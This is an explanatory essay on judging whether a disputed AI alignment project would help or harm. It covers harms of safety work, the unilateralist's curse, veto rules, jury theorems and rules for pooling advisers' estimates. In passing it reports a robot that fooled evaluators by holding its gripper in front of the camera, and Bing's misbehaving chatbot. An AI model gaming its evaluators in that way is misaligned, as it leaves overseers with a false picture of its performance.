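# Checking whether a disputed AI alignment project would help or harm before starting it: consultation, pre-mortems, expert panels and surveys

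## What a contested-sign project is and how researchers check one

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Most people who do it hope to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The *sign* of a project is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). A *contested-sign project* is one that some informed people judge positive and others judge negative. Its critics would rather it did not exist, which is a stronger objection than the usual one that a project wastes effort.

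One person can often start such a project without asking anybody, so that person is responsible for checking it. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* points out that working on an important problem that few others work on gives a researcher a chance to do great good, but also increases the damage a mistake can do.

Much of the disagreement about sign comes from differing *threat models*. A threat model is a person's account of how AI is most likely to cause catastrophe. For example, one researcher expects AI systems to slip out of human control, while another expects a government or a company to seize power with the help of obedient ones. In a remark reproduced in Anthony DiGiovanni's collection *Quotes*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin observes that people who are about equally well informed put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from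 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone at the high end will accept policies that leave powerful AI in few hands, despite regretting the side effects, while someone at the low end will think those policies create more risk than they remove. They can disagree without either having made a mistake in reasoning, and better data on how the policies work would not resolve the disagreement. In Wiblin's experience, talking helps somewhat, but people have not converged.

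### How alignment work can do harm

Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) is a recent statement of the worry. It opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the interviewer, Wiblin, asked him whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49" and expected them to move closer to even as people noticed more considerations. He still called AI safety a great cause to work in.

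That sounds bleaker than it is, because Karnofsky was considering effects over the next several billion years. Wiblin replied that over 20 to 50 years he would give work on alignment or security odds of about 60 to 40, and Karnofsky largely agreed that such odds are more reasonable with a narrower scope. Two advisers can therefore disagree about whether a project would help or harm merely because they are considering different time horizons, so the question put to them should specify one.

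Schmied thinks there is about a 60% chance that the AI safety field has done more good than harm so far, though he holds that figure very loosely. He wrote the list because he knew of no good one covering AI safety broadly. Most of its eight entries concern capabilities, reassurance, politics or power. He also remarks in passing that the discussion sometimes strikes him as overconfident, which could bias people towards action.

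A *capabilities externality* is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more powerful sooner. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways this can happen, the plainest of which is commercial. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, teaches models to refuse harmful requests and also makes them more useful. More useful models bring in more revenue, which funds the next, more capable generation. Safety research can also inspire capabilities work directly. One group that designed a new kind of language model credited interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, with inspiring the design. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights add much, since so many people already pursue capabilities on purpose. Schmied points to a larger effect,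 the role that concern about AI safety played in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

False reassurance does harm when other people act on it. Alignment work has to show that a system will *not* do something, even under conditions nobody tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that for this purpose, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object, which fooled the people judging whether it had grasped it. They suggest that the world may have gained when Microsoft neglected to train the worst behaviour out of its Bing chatbot in 2023, because the chatbot did little damage and alerted many people to the problem.

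Partly successful alignment work can be dangerous even when it misleads nobody about a system's safety. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too risky for everyone else. Alignment work that moves a system into this valley but not out of it makes things worse. Wei Dai argues that company leaders will hold back a system while they can see problems with it, so solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. The work may therefore have negative value. This argument assumes that the obscure problems are serious and that the visible ones are what delays release. A reader who doubts either assumption will keep the ordinary view that solving problems is good.

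Political harm is harder to specify. Schmied lists bad regulation, a higher risk of conflict between great powers, and activism that turns people against the cause. Technical research can also cause political harm because, as Karnofsky says, what it seems to show about the difficulty of alignment will shape policy. He adds that a researcher might do net harm just by annoying the wrong person, and says he has heard many such stories. In AI, he says, some coalition is usually working for the opposite of what a given project is trying to achieve, whereas in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

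Alignment projects can also affect who holds power, because a method that makes a model obey serves whoever gives the orders. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in the conference paper *Position*, describe real cases of alignment methods being used for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Teaching a model to refuse these prompts is technically the same as teaching it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. The cases show that alignment methods can serve a censor, but not that one more alignment paper gives the censor much he lacked. Ball and Hackemann themselves reject a halt to alignment research, arguing that poorly aligned systems already hurt people and that the danger grows as systems act more on their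 own. Schmied raises a concern beyond censorship, arguing that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and that many safety projects make a human takeover more likely relative to an AI takeover.

The other items on his list are more speculative or more diffuse. Efforts to control AI systems could turn those systems against people, or could wrong the systems if they have interests that matter morally. The field could also lose some of its integrity as it grows and professionalises. Readers added more items in the comments, including violence by people frightened by the arguments and neglect of other threats to humanity.

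A list like this doesn't show how large each harm would be. Schmied gives no magnitudes. Guest and colleagues order their list roughly by expected harm but say they made no rigorous attempt to rank the entries. They also expect that institutions can mitigate the problems well enough to make support for alignment work highly beneficial. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to tell whether a project is good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary judgment. A researcher deciding whether to start a project can best use the list as a set of questions to ask other people.

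### One researcher, five peers and two ways to go wrong

Suppose a researcher has built a tool that lets anyone who runs it steer an AI model's behaviour more easily and reliably than before. She could put it online tonight, and no one could stop her. She asks five peers she trusts, all of whom understand how the tool works, and they disagree about whether she should release it. Those who mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control welcome the tool. Others ask who will use it to steer models, or point out that companies will use it to ship better products sooner. One tells her flatly not to release it.

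She might trust her own favourable judgment and publish. But she is probably not the only person who could build such a tool, and if each of them decides alone, the tool comes out as soon as the most optimistic one likes the idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this pattern the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, harmful actions happen too often because the most optimistic person decides. Ordinary variation in honest estimates is enough to cause this, even without selfishness or a general bias towards action. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many others had been able to do the same.

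Or she might drop the tool because one of the five told her to. This is a *veto rule*: a project is dropped if any one adviser objects, so the most pessimistic adviser decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat the power to spoil an initiative as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. A researcher who follows a veto rule gives each adviser that power, perhaps without telling them. The rule also puts diligent researchers at a disadvantage, because the more people they consult, the more likely it is that someone objects.

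The second error is much harder to notice afterwards. A harmful release may cause a visible incident, but a useful tool that was never released produces no such evidence, and its author can go on thinking she was prudent. In a 2018 talk on avoiding accidental harm, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer complained that discussion of the subject tends to be reduced to "Doing projects is good" or its opposite. They thought the answer lay somewhere in the middle, which is right but doesn't help the researcher decide what to do with five conflicting replies.

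### Four ways to ask

An *adviser* here is anyone whose judgment the researcher seeks before acting, whether in a chat, a panel or a survey. The researcher can ask for it in four main ways.

Informal sounding means describing the project to trusted peers and asking what they think. Lempel and Wiblin's 80,000 Hours article on accidental harm recommends it before any risky project in a delicate field, because an outsider often lacks the experience to see why others have left a promising gap alone. It is fast and private, but the range of opinions it yields depends on whom the researcher asks, and friends often share a threat model.

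A *pre-mortem* is an exercise in which people suppose that a plan has already failed and write down why. *Performing a Project Premortem*, by the psychologist Gary Klein (2007), describes a version in which the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason each until none are left. The exercise produces possible reasons for failure but doesn't measure how likely each one is. Klein was writing about business projects that miss their own goals, so people checking a contested-sign project need to suppose instead that the tool worked, people adopted it, and the world is worse off.

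In the *Delphi method*, panel members answer questions anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised it for military forecasting, and *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes its present use in medicine and policy. *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (i2insights, 2023) lists a statistical summary of the group's response as one of the method's defining features, so a panel produces estimates and some record of how they changed. The *IDEA protocol* is a Delphi variant with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

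A *sign survey* is a questionnaire about whether a project or research area is positive or negative overall, and by how much. It can reach many more people than a panel, though each person gives the question less thought. The researcher can learn from the distribution of answers whether a large minority or almost nobody agrees with the peer who said no.

### Starting, publishing and scaling up

"Should I do this project?" usually runs together three decisions that may need different checks.

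Starting a project is the easiest step to reverse. A few weeks of private work commit the researcher to little, so a conversation or a short pre-mortem may be enough of a check. One reason to still seek advice early is that, as Klein observes, people who have put a lot into a project tend to press on regardless. The researcher in the example, who first seeks advice when the tool is finished, will be less receptive to objections than she would have been at the start.

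The unilateralist's curse is most serious for publication, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have copied it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and the others can no longer keep it secret. Researchers also have options between silence and full release. Guest and colleagues suggest that they consider sharing some double-edged findings only with people who work on safeguards, though they concede that this hampers scrutiny and will often be the wrong choice. An adviser who objects to posting the code may accept showing it to a dozen safety researchers, so it helps to ask about each option separately.

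Scaling up means hiring, raising money and persuading companies to adopt the tool. Harms that depend on wide use, such as faster product development or more power for whoever controls the models, occur mostly at this stage. Scaling up is usually slow enough to allow time for a panel or a survey, and it can be done in steps. If users access the tool through the researcher's own server, she can change it or shut it off if evidence suggests it is harmful, but only until she releases the code.

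## Formal models of acting alone, voting and giving everyone a veto

A formal model can show how often acting alone, voting and obeying a single objector each lead to the wrong decision when people's judgments are honest, right on average and somewhat noisy. No such model can establish whether the researcher's steering tool would do good or harm.

### One optimist among five

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has a true value, V*, which is positive if the project does good overall and negative if it does harm. Each of N people could carry it out alone. None of them knows V*, but each has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, so one person's error doesn't help predict another's. All of them care only about the common good, and each acts if her own estimate is above zero.

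Suppose the project is harmful, and let p be the chance that one person mistakes it for a good one. She holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and V* is −1. A person then wrongly acts only if her error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is 29% if two people can act, 58% if five can, and 97% if twenty can.

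The risk also depends on how bad the project is. With five people, someone acts only 11% of the time when V* is −2, because few people misjudge a project that harmful, but 84% of the time when V* is −0.5. If informed people disagree about a project because their estimates are noisy, its true value is probably near zero, where the curse is most common.

The unilateralist's curse can affect even very reliable people. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, each with a 90% chance of judging a difficult intervention correctly. If the intervention is harmful and any of the ten can launch it, the formula gives a 65% chance that at least one will.

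The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates the item wins it and overpays. With standard normal errors, the most optimistic of five people overshoots by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.87, while the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows. A general bias towards optimism would be a separate problem, and would make the decision unsafe even when only one person is deciding. If people lean towards caution, the winner's curse may partly offset that bias.

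### The same mistake with the sign reversed

Bostrom and colleagues use a Norse myth to introduce cases in which any one person can spoil a project. In the myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

Suppose the project is good, with V* = +1, and one objection is enough to stop it. An adviser wrongly objects if her error falls below −1, which again happens 16% of the time, so the chance that at least one of five advisers objects is again 58%. A veto rule therefore blocks a good project as often as letting each person act alone launches an equally bad one.

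For five people with standard normal errors, the rules compare as follows:

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good project stops (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can launch it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Two objections stop it | 0.3% | 18% |
| One objection stops it (veto rule) | 0.01% | 58% |

The veto rule prevents nearly all harmful releases, because a harmful project goes ahead only if all five advisers misjudge it. If the researcher instead stops only when at least two advisers object, she keeps most of that protection and gives up far fewer good projects.

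Which row is best depends on how much worse one error is than the other. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) builds on an older theory of how organisations screen proposals, and proves that the worse a false approval is, the stricter the rule should be. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, then asks five independent advisers who are each right 84% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3, and each objection divides them by the same number. After four approvals and one objection, the odds are 5.3 cubed, or about 150 to 1, that the tool is good. Shelving it at that point makes sense only if releasing a bad tool would be at least about 150 times as bad as shelving a good one.

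Someone who thinks the stakes are that unequal can defend a veto rule on those grounds, but their argument should state the ratio so that others can dispute it. The figure of 150 also depends on the advisers being accurate and independent, and it falls quickly if they are neither.

When advisers are equally accurate, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the margin once the votes are counted. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before the count, the majority has a 94% chance of being right, but if the vote is eight to six, the chance is only about 84%. When five advisers split three to two, the majority is no more reliable than a single adviser, so a researcher who knows only that most of them approved could greatly overestimate the evidence for the project.

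### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who act for the common good and could each launch or block a project alone. Under it, each person should become just enough less willing to do either that, if everyone did the same, the group would no longer lean towards acting or blocking. The name is a little unfortunate, because some ways of following the principle leave people free to believe whatever they like. The paper's slogan for those is "comply in action, defy in thought".

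The obvious remedy is for people to share what they know. If five people with standard normal errors average their numerical estimates, the average has the wrong sign about 1.3% of the time when V* = −1, compared with 3% for a majority vote, because a vote discards information about how good or bad each person thinks the project is. But talking takes time, people may not know who else could act, and sometimes disclosure is the disputed act. People may also still disagree after sharing all the facts.

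People who can't talk to each other can each set a higher bar for going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best bar for a case in which the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of one. Each person should go ahead only if her estimate is above zero when she alone could act, above 0.54 when two people could, and above 1 when four could. With four people and V* at −1, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful launch from about 50% to 9%. But a good project with V* at +1 then goes undone about 6% of the time, which almost never happens with a bar of zero. To set the right bar, each person must know roughly how many others could act and how noisy their judgments are, and must trust them to use the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people will rarely manage the calculation.

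A group can also hand the decision to one member. The paper's deliberately silly example is letting the tallest person decide. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so a group of five errs as often as one person deciding alone. Harmful projects go ahead 16% of the time instead of 58%, but the share of good projects that get stopped rises from almost none to 16%. Deferring to existing laws or customs can have the same effect, though if the laws are national and the project is global, the most permissive country decides.

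The remedy they develop furthest is a majority vote among those able to act, which everyone then obeys. The vote follows the median opinion, so one extreme estimate can't swing the result.

When no vote is possible, a person can imagine one and act only if she thinks a majority of those able to act would favour it. This removes the unilateralist's curse if people predict each other's views accurately. They often don't, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but the exercise still restrains the keenest person if she realises she is unusually keen. The researcher could do this in an evening, before telling anyone about the tool.

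### What it would mean if nobody else acted

So far, the people in the model have followed their own estimates without considering what the others' behaviour implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, points out that sensible people wouldn't do this. Its argument comes from *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 study of juries.

In the post's version, each of n people can publish a risky paper, and publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private impression that is right with probability a, where a > 1/2. Consider someone whose impression is favourable. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, so she should decide as if nobody else will. If the others follow their own impressions and none of them publishes, all n − 1 of them must have formed unfavourable ones.

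There are two ways this could have come about. Publication may be good, in which case she is right and everyone else is wrong, which has probability a(1 − a)^(n − 1). Or it may be bad, in which case she is wrong and everyone else is right, which has probability (1 − a)a^(n − 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the chance that publication is good:

1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(n − 2)).

With three or more people, this probability is below one half. For five people who are each right 84% of the time, it is less than 1%. She should therefore stay silent, even though she likes the idea and has heard nothing from anyone else.

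But the others can reason in the same way. If they do, they stay silent whatever they think, and she learns nothing from their silence. She might as well trust her impression and publish, and so might they, which brings back the original problem. In the stable solution, people randomise. Those with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one publish with a probability that leaves each of them indifferent between publishing and not. If there are 15 people, their impressions are right 75% of the time and both errors are equally bad, that probability is about 15%.

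If all fifteen followed their impressions, someone would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. When they randomise, this falls to about 43%, though a good paper now goes unpublished about 18% of the time. Adding more people barely changes either number.

Randomising in silence is still a poor way to decide. Averaged over good and bad papers, the fifteen people err about 30% of the time. They would err 25% of the time if one of them decided for everybody, and less than 2% of the time if they took a majority vote. The vote does much better because it uses all fifteen impressions, while people who randomise in silence leave most of them unused.

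Stuart Armstrong (2012) had already proved a general version of this in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. If identical people can't communicate, the best strategy they can all share is one that nobody gains by abandoning alone. He added that they could plausibly do better by taking different roles, which is how the tallest-decides rule gets its advantage. Testing whether real people reason this way takes experiments, such as the eight that Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) report in *It Only Takes One*.

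The same reasoning can weaken veto rules. On a jury that must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence may conclude that the others noticed something she missed, and vote guilty too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can then produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. An adviser who knows that any single objection would stop a project is in a similar position. Her objection matters only if everybody else approved, so a modest adviser may keep quiet, and the veto rule then loses some of the protection that was the main reason to adopt it.

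*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) reaches a more favourable conclusion about unanimity when jurors can talk before voting or a mistrial is possible. Under fairly general conditions, jurors in these cases vote sincerely, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. For an alignment project, a rough equivalent of a mistrial is sending the tool back for changes and another round of advice after an objection, rather than abandoning it. An adviser then has less reason to suppress a doubt.

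### Where other safeguards already exist

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often manage the problem already. He imagines a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, even though she is competing with many others who might have held back, because drug development has many later stages for finding side effects. Similarly, society can benefit when an entrepreneur tries a venture that most people think is worthless, even if they are right.

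Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for small chances of enormous harm, for badly regulated areas and for new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. His test is also useful within a single project, because the answer can change from one stage to the next. Starting work on the tool is like passing on the molecule, because there are still many chances to stop. Posting the code is like that only if someone downstream can still catch the problem.

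### Advisers who make the same mistakes

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives conditions under which majority voting works well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it in modern form. If voters judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of error approaches zero.

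The theorem's weakest assumption is that the peers' judgments are independent. Their judgments will be correlated if they have read the same papers, learned the same concepts or rely on the same evidence, even if the researcher questions them separately so that nobody hears anybody else's answer. When that evidence misleads one of them, it probably misleads the others too. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but they don't become infallible. If the shared evidence points the wrong way in one case out of five, even an enormous panel will be wrong in about a fifth of cases.

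In Li and Hai's model, each adviser's judgment combines a component shared by all the advisers with one of her own, and a "latent correlation" between 0 and 1 measures the size of the shared part. If the five advisers from the table have a latent correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate rises from 3% to about 11%, and adding any number of advisers would reduce it only to about 8%. The veto rule blocks a good project about 41% of the time instead of 58%, because the advisers now tend to object to the same projects.

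Correlation between advisers changes the weight of a lone objection much more. Four approvals against one objection meant odds of 150 to 1 that the project was good when the advisers were independent, but mean odds of about 6 to 1 at a latent correlation of 0.5. Stopping because of one objector out of five would then be right if a wrongful release were only seven or eight times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The case against a veto rule is therefore much weaker when the supporters all think alike. This doesn't justify the rule in general, since a lone objector can also be mistaken, but the researcher should find out how independent her four supporters are before she overrules the objector.

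A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, at least for language models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. The latent correlation between openly available models from different families averaged nearly 0.6. Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, so asking the same chatbot five times adds almost no information. Losses fell by about 16% when Li and Hai allowed for correlation and set the number of approvals required according to how bad a wrong approval or a wrong rejection would be, instead of always following the majority. Most of that gain came from weighing the two errors. However, these tasks had known answers, and nobody can calculate the correlation in the same way for people judging whether an alignment project would help or harm.

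It helps to choose advisers who are likely to make different mistakes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Krishna Ladha showing that a majority can become more accurate when the errors of different groups run in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. Two peers from a rival school of thought may therefore improve the researcher's panel more than five who share her views. Li and Hai find that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than it looks if advisers err together more often on bad projects than on good ones.

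### Unequal skill and different goals

The calculations above assume that all advisers are equally accurate, and the assumed accuracy is generous. At 60% accuracy, a majority vote of five advisers is wrong 32% of the time, and four approvals against one objection give odds of only 3.4 to 1 that the project would help, even if the advisers are independent. Nobody knows how accurately informed people can judge whether an alignment project would help or harm, so the error rates in the table are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting results.

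How well a group does also depends on how accuracy is spread among its members, not just on the average. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares two juries of three whose members are right 70% of the time on average. In the first, each member is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right 78% of the time. In the second, two members are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, so the majority is always right. Under a veto rule, the second jury would block nine good projects out of ten, because the third member would wrongly reject them.

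*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold for an arbitrary collection of independent voters, but almost certain to hold if votes are weighted accurately enough by competence. The researcher has little to base such weights on, however, because nobody has an agreed list of past alignment projects that did more harm than good. Seniority and confidence are easy to observe but may have little to do with accuracy on this question.

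The model also assumes that V* is the same for everyone. Two advisers with different goals or time horizons are estimating different quantities, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A more precise question removes some of this disagreement. For example, whether a release would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years is hard to know, but the answer doesn't depend on who is asked. Differences between threat models are harder to deal with, because they are not random errors that cancel out as more people vote.

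### Mavericks who were right

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that under their principle it seems Galileo should have stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they call this embarrassing. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

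One reply to this objection is that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. Hindsight is also less conclusive than the objection assumes. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Even so, Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

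Their main reply is that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm. Past scholars may have been far too deferential to authority, in which case the curse pushed them back towards the right amount of independence. The 2013 version adds that pursuing science and innovation may have been one large gamble that succeeded by luck, even if it was unwise on the evidence at the time.

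If the mavericks were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting an excess of deference, and some of that deference survives, removing the curse alone would make matters worse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's habit of going along with the group may already bring them close to the right level of caution. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the pressure to conform has weakened in science, which now rewards originality, but they don't measure this.

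The reply keeps the mathematics but makes the advice conditional. How far a researcher should restrain herself depends on how strongly her colleagues, funders and employer already discourage disputed work, a factor the model omits. If they already discourage it strongly, she has less reason to add a rule of her own.

### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues describe a vote among the people able to carry out the project. This group is fairly easy to identify, but it may be biased. People who decided years ago that a method was dangerous may never have learned to build it, which leaves the vote to those who liked the idea and acquired the skills. A poll of everyone who could release a steering tool would probably lean towards release for this reason alone.

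A wider vote could include everyone competent to judge the project, or everyone it would affect. Ellsberg might have won a vote of everyone affected, because the American public and opponents of the war had an interest in the papers that his colleagues didn't share. A norm of voting among insiders can also help a powerful group act together, which is good for everyone else only if the group's aims are good. The 2013 version illustrates this risk with a cartel of mafia bosses.

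Widening the vote is a problem when the project is to reveal something dangerous. Outsiders can't judge whether to publish a recipe they haven't seen, but showing it to them would amount to publishing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret while the rest of the world did not. Some people who could act should arguably be excluded from the vote. If one of five countries intends to cool the climate whatever the others decide, it is not obvious that it should have a say in a vote that binds only the other four.

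The researcher's five peers are a small sample of the wider group of people competent to judge the tool. None of them built it, so consulting them is not a vote of the original kind. It is still a useful check on the optimism of those who build such tools, provided she didn't choose the peers because they share it. She should also consider how many other people could release something similar and what they have probably concluded. If several competent groups have had such a tool for a year and none has released it, their restraint is evidence against release, which her five peers may not have considered.

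## Combining judgments when advisers hold different threat models

The researcher's five peers disagree about her steering tool partly because they hold different threat models. If three favour release and two oppose it, a yes/no count doesn't show whether the two opponents have a lower opinion of the tool than the other three, or only think that the danger it adds to is more likely.

When five advisers split three to two over a proposed tool, they may still agree about its effects. All five might think the tool would do harm if the main danger is people seizing power with obedient AI, and good if it isn't. They would then disagree about whether that is the main danger, and another hour discussing the tool's features would probably not change the vote.

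### Three numbers from each adviser

The researcher can recover much of what the count leaves out by asking each adviser for three numbers. Let A be the threat model on which the tool looks worst: that the likeliest route to an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years is a person, company or government using obedient AI to seize power. She asks each adviser for the probability of A (p), the value of releasing the tool if A is true (a), and the value of releasing it if A is false (b). An adviser's overall estimate is then

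p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The advisers need a common unit, or one person's −8 might mean the same as another's −4. For instance, +1 could stand for the good that a solid but ordinary alignment paper does, and −1 for an equal amount of harm. Zero stands for not releasing the tool, including the possibility that somebody else releases a similar one anyway.

Suppose the five answer as follows:

| Adviser | Probability of A | Value if A | Value if not A | Total |
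|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −4 | +3 | +1.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −3 | +3 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −3 | +3 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −4 | +3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −8 | +2 | −7.0 |

All five advisers agree that the tool would be harmful on balance if A is true and helpful if it is false. The two who oppose release do so for different reasons. The fourth adviser judges the tool exactly as the first does and opposes release only because he thinks A is more likely. If everyone put the probability of A at 0.4, his total would rise to +0.2 and he would join the majority. The fifth adviser's total would still be −2.0, because he also expects about twice as much harm as the others do.

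If two threat models are too few, the researcher can list more, ask for a probability and a value for each, multiply each value by its probability, and add the results. The threat models must then be mutually exclusive and their probabilities must sum to one, so "both dangers are equally serious" may need a separate entry. Each added threat model makes the questionnaire more tiring, and two are probably enough when one question mainly determines whether a tool helps or harms.

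### What each rule does with an outlier

The same fifteen numbers support opposite decisions, depending on how the researcher combines them:

| Rule | Result | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Median of the totals | +0.6 | Yes |
| Trimmed mean of the totals (drop the highest and lowest) | +0.43 | Yes |
| Median of each of the three numbers | +0.2 | Yes |
| Pooled odds for A, with median values | −0.35 | No |
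| Mean of each of the three numbers | −0.51 | No |
| Mean of the totals | −0.82 | No |
| Veto rule | Two objections | No |

The median of the totals depends only on the third adviser. If the fifth had put the harm at −80 instead of −8, the median would still be +0.6, but the mean would fall from −0.82 to −13.8. Trimming is a compromise between the median and the mean. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) describes the median as the most extreme form of trimming, in which only one forecast remains. With five advisers, dropping the highest and lowest totals completely removes the first adviser's favorable estimate and the fifth adviser's warning.

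Taking the median of each number separately gives a probability of 0.4 and values of −4 and +3, for a total of +0.2. No adviser gave that combination, since the probability is the third adviser's and the values are the first adviser's. Treating the numbers separately also loses any connection between an adviser's answers. The fifth adviser, for example, thinks A is both more likely and more harmful than anyone else does. Averaging the advisers' totals keeps that connection, so it gives −0.82, while averaging the three numbers separately gives −0.51.

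Pooling odds combines probabilities, so the values need a separate rule. If A has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the advisers' odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) gives an equivalent method of averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. Here the five odds are 0.25, 0.43, 0.67, 1 and 9. Their product is 0.64, its fifth root is 0.92, and the pooled probability is 48%.

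This rule gives great weight to confident answers. If the fifth adviser had said 0.99 instead of 0.9, the pooled probability would rise from 48% to 60%, and at 0.999 it would reach 70%. The plain mean would rise only from 46% to 48%. If he had said he was certain, the pooled probability would be 100% whatever the others thought, so anyone willing to claim certainty could override the others. The researcher could reasonably limit answers to between, say, 1% and 99%.

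With median values of −4 and +3, release breaks even when the probability of A is 3/7, or 43%. The median probability is 40%, which favors release, but the mean is 46% and the pooled odds give 48%, which both count against it. All three rules are defensible, and their results differ by only eight points, but nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to tell whether release would help or harm.

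Tests on questions with known answers haven't shown any one rule for combining forecasts to be best. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared several rules for combining the forecasts of three language models. Their squared-error scores ranged from 0.194 for the geometric means to 0.197 for the median and the trimmed mean, a gap far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.023. In the COVID-19 comparison, the median and one form of trimming did best overall. Jaime Sevilla's *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021) recommends pooled odds by default because they beat the mean and the median in the two large evaluations he knew of. He adds that the weight given to each forecaster seems to matter far more than the choice of rule. His suggested weights come partly from track records, which the researcher's advisers don't have.

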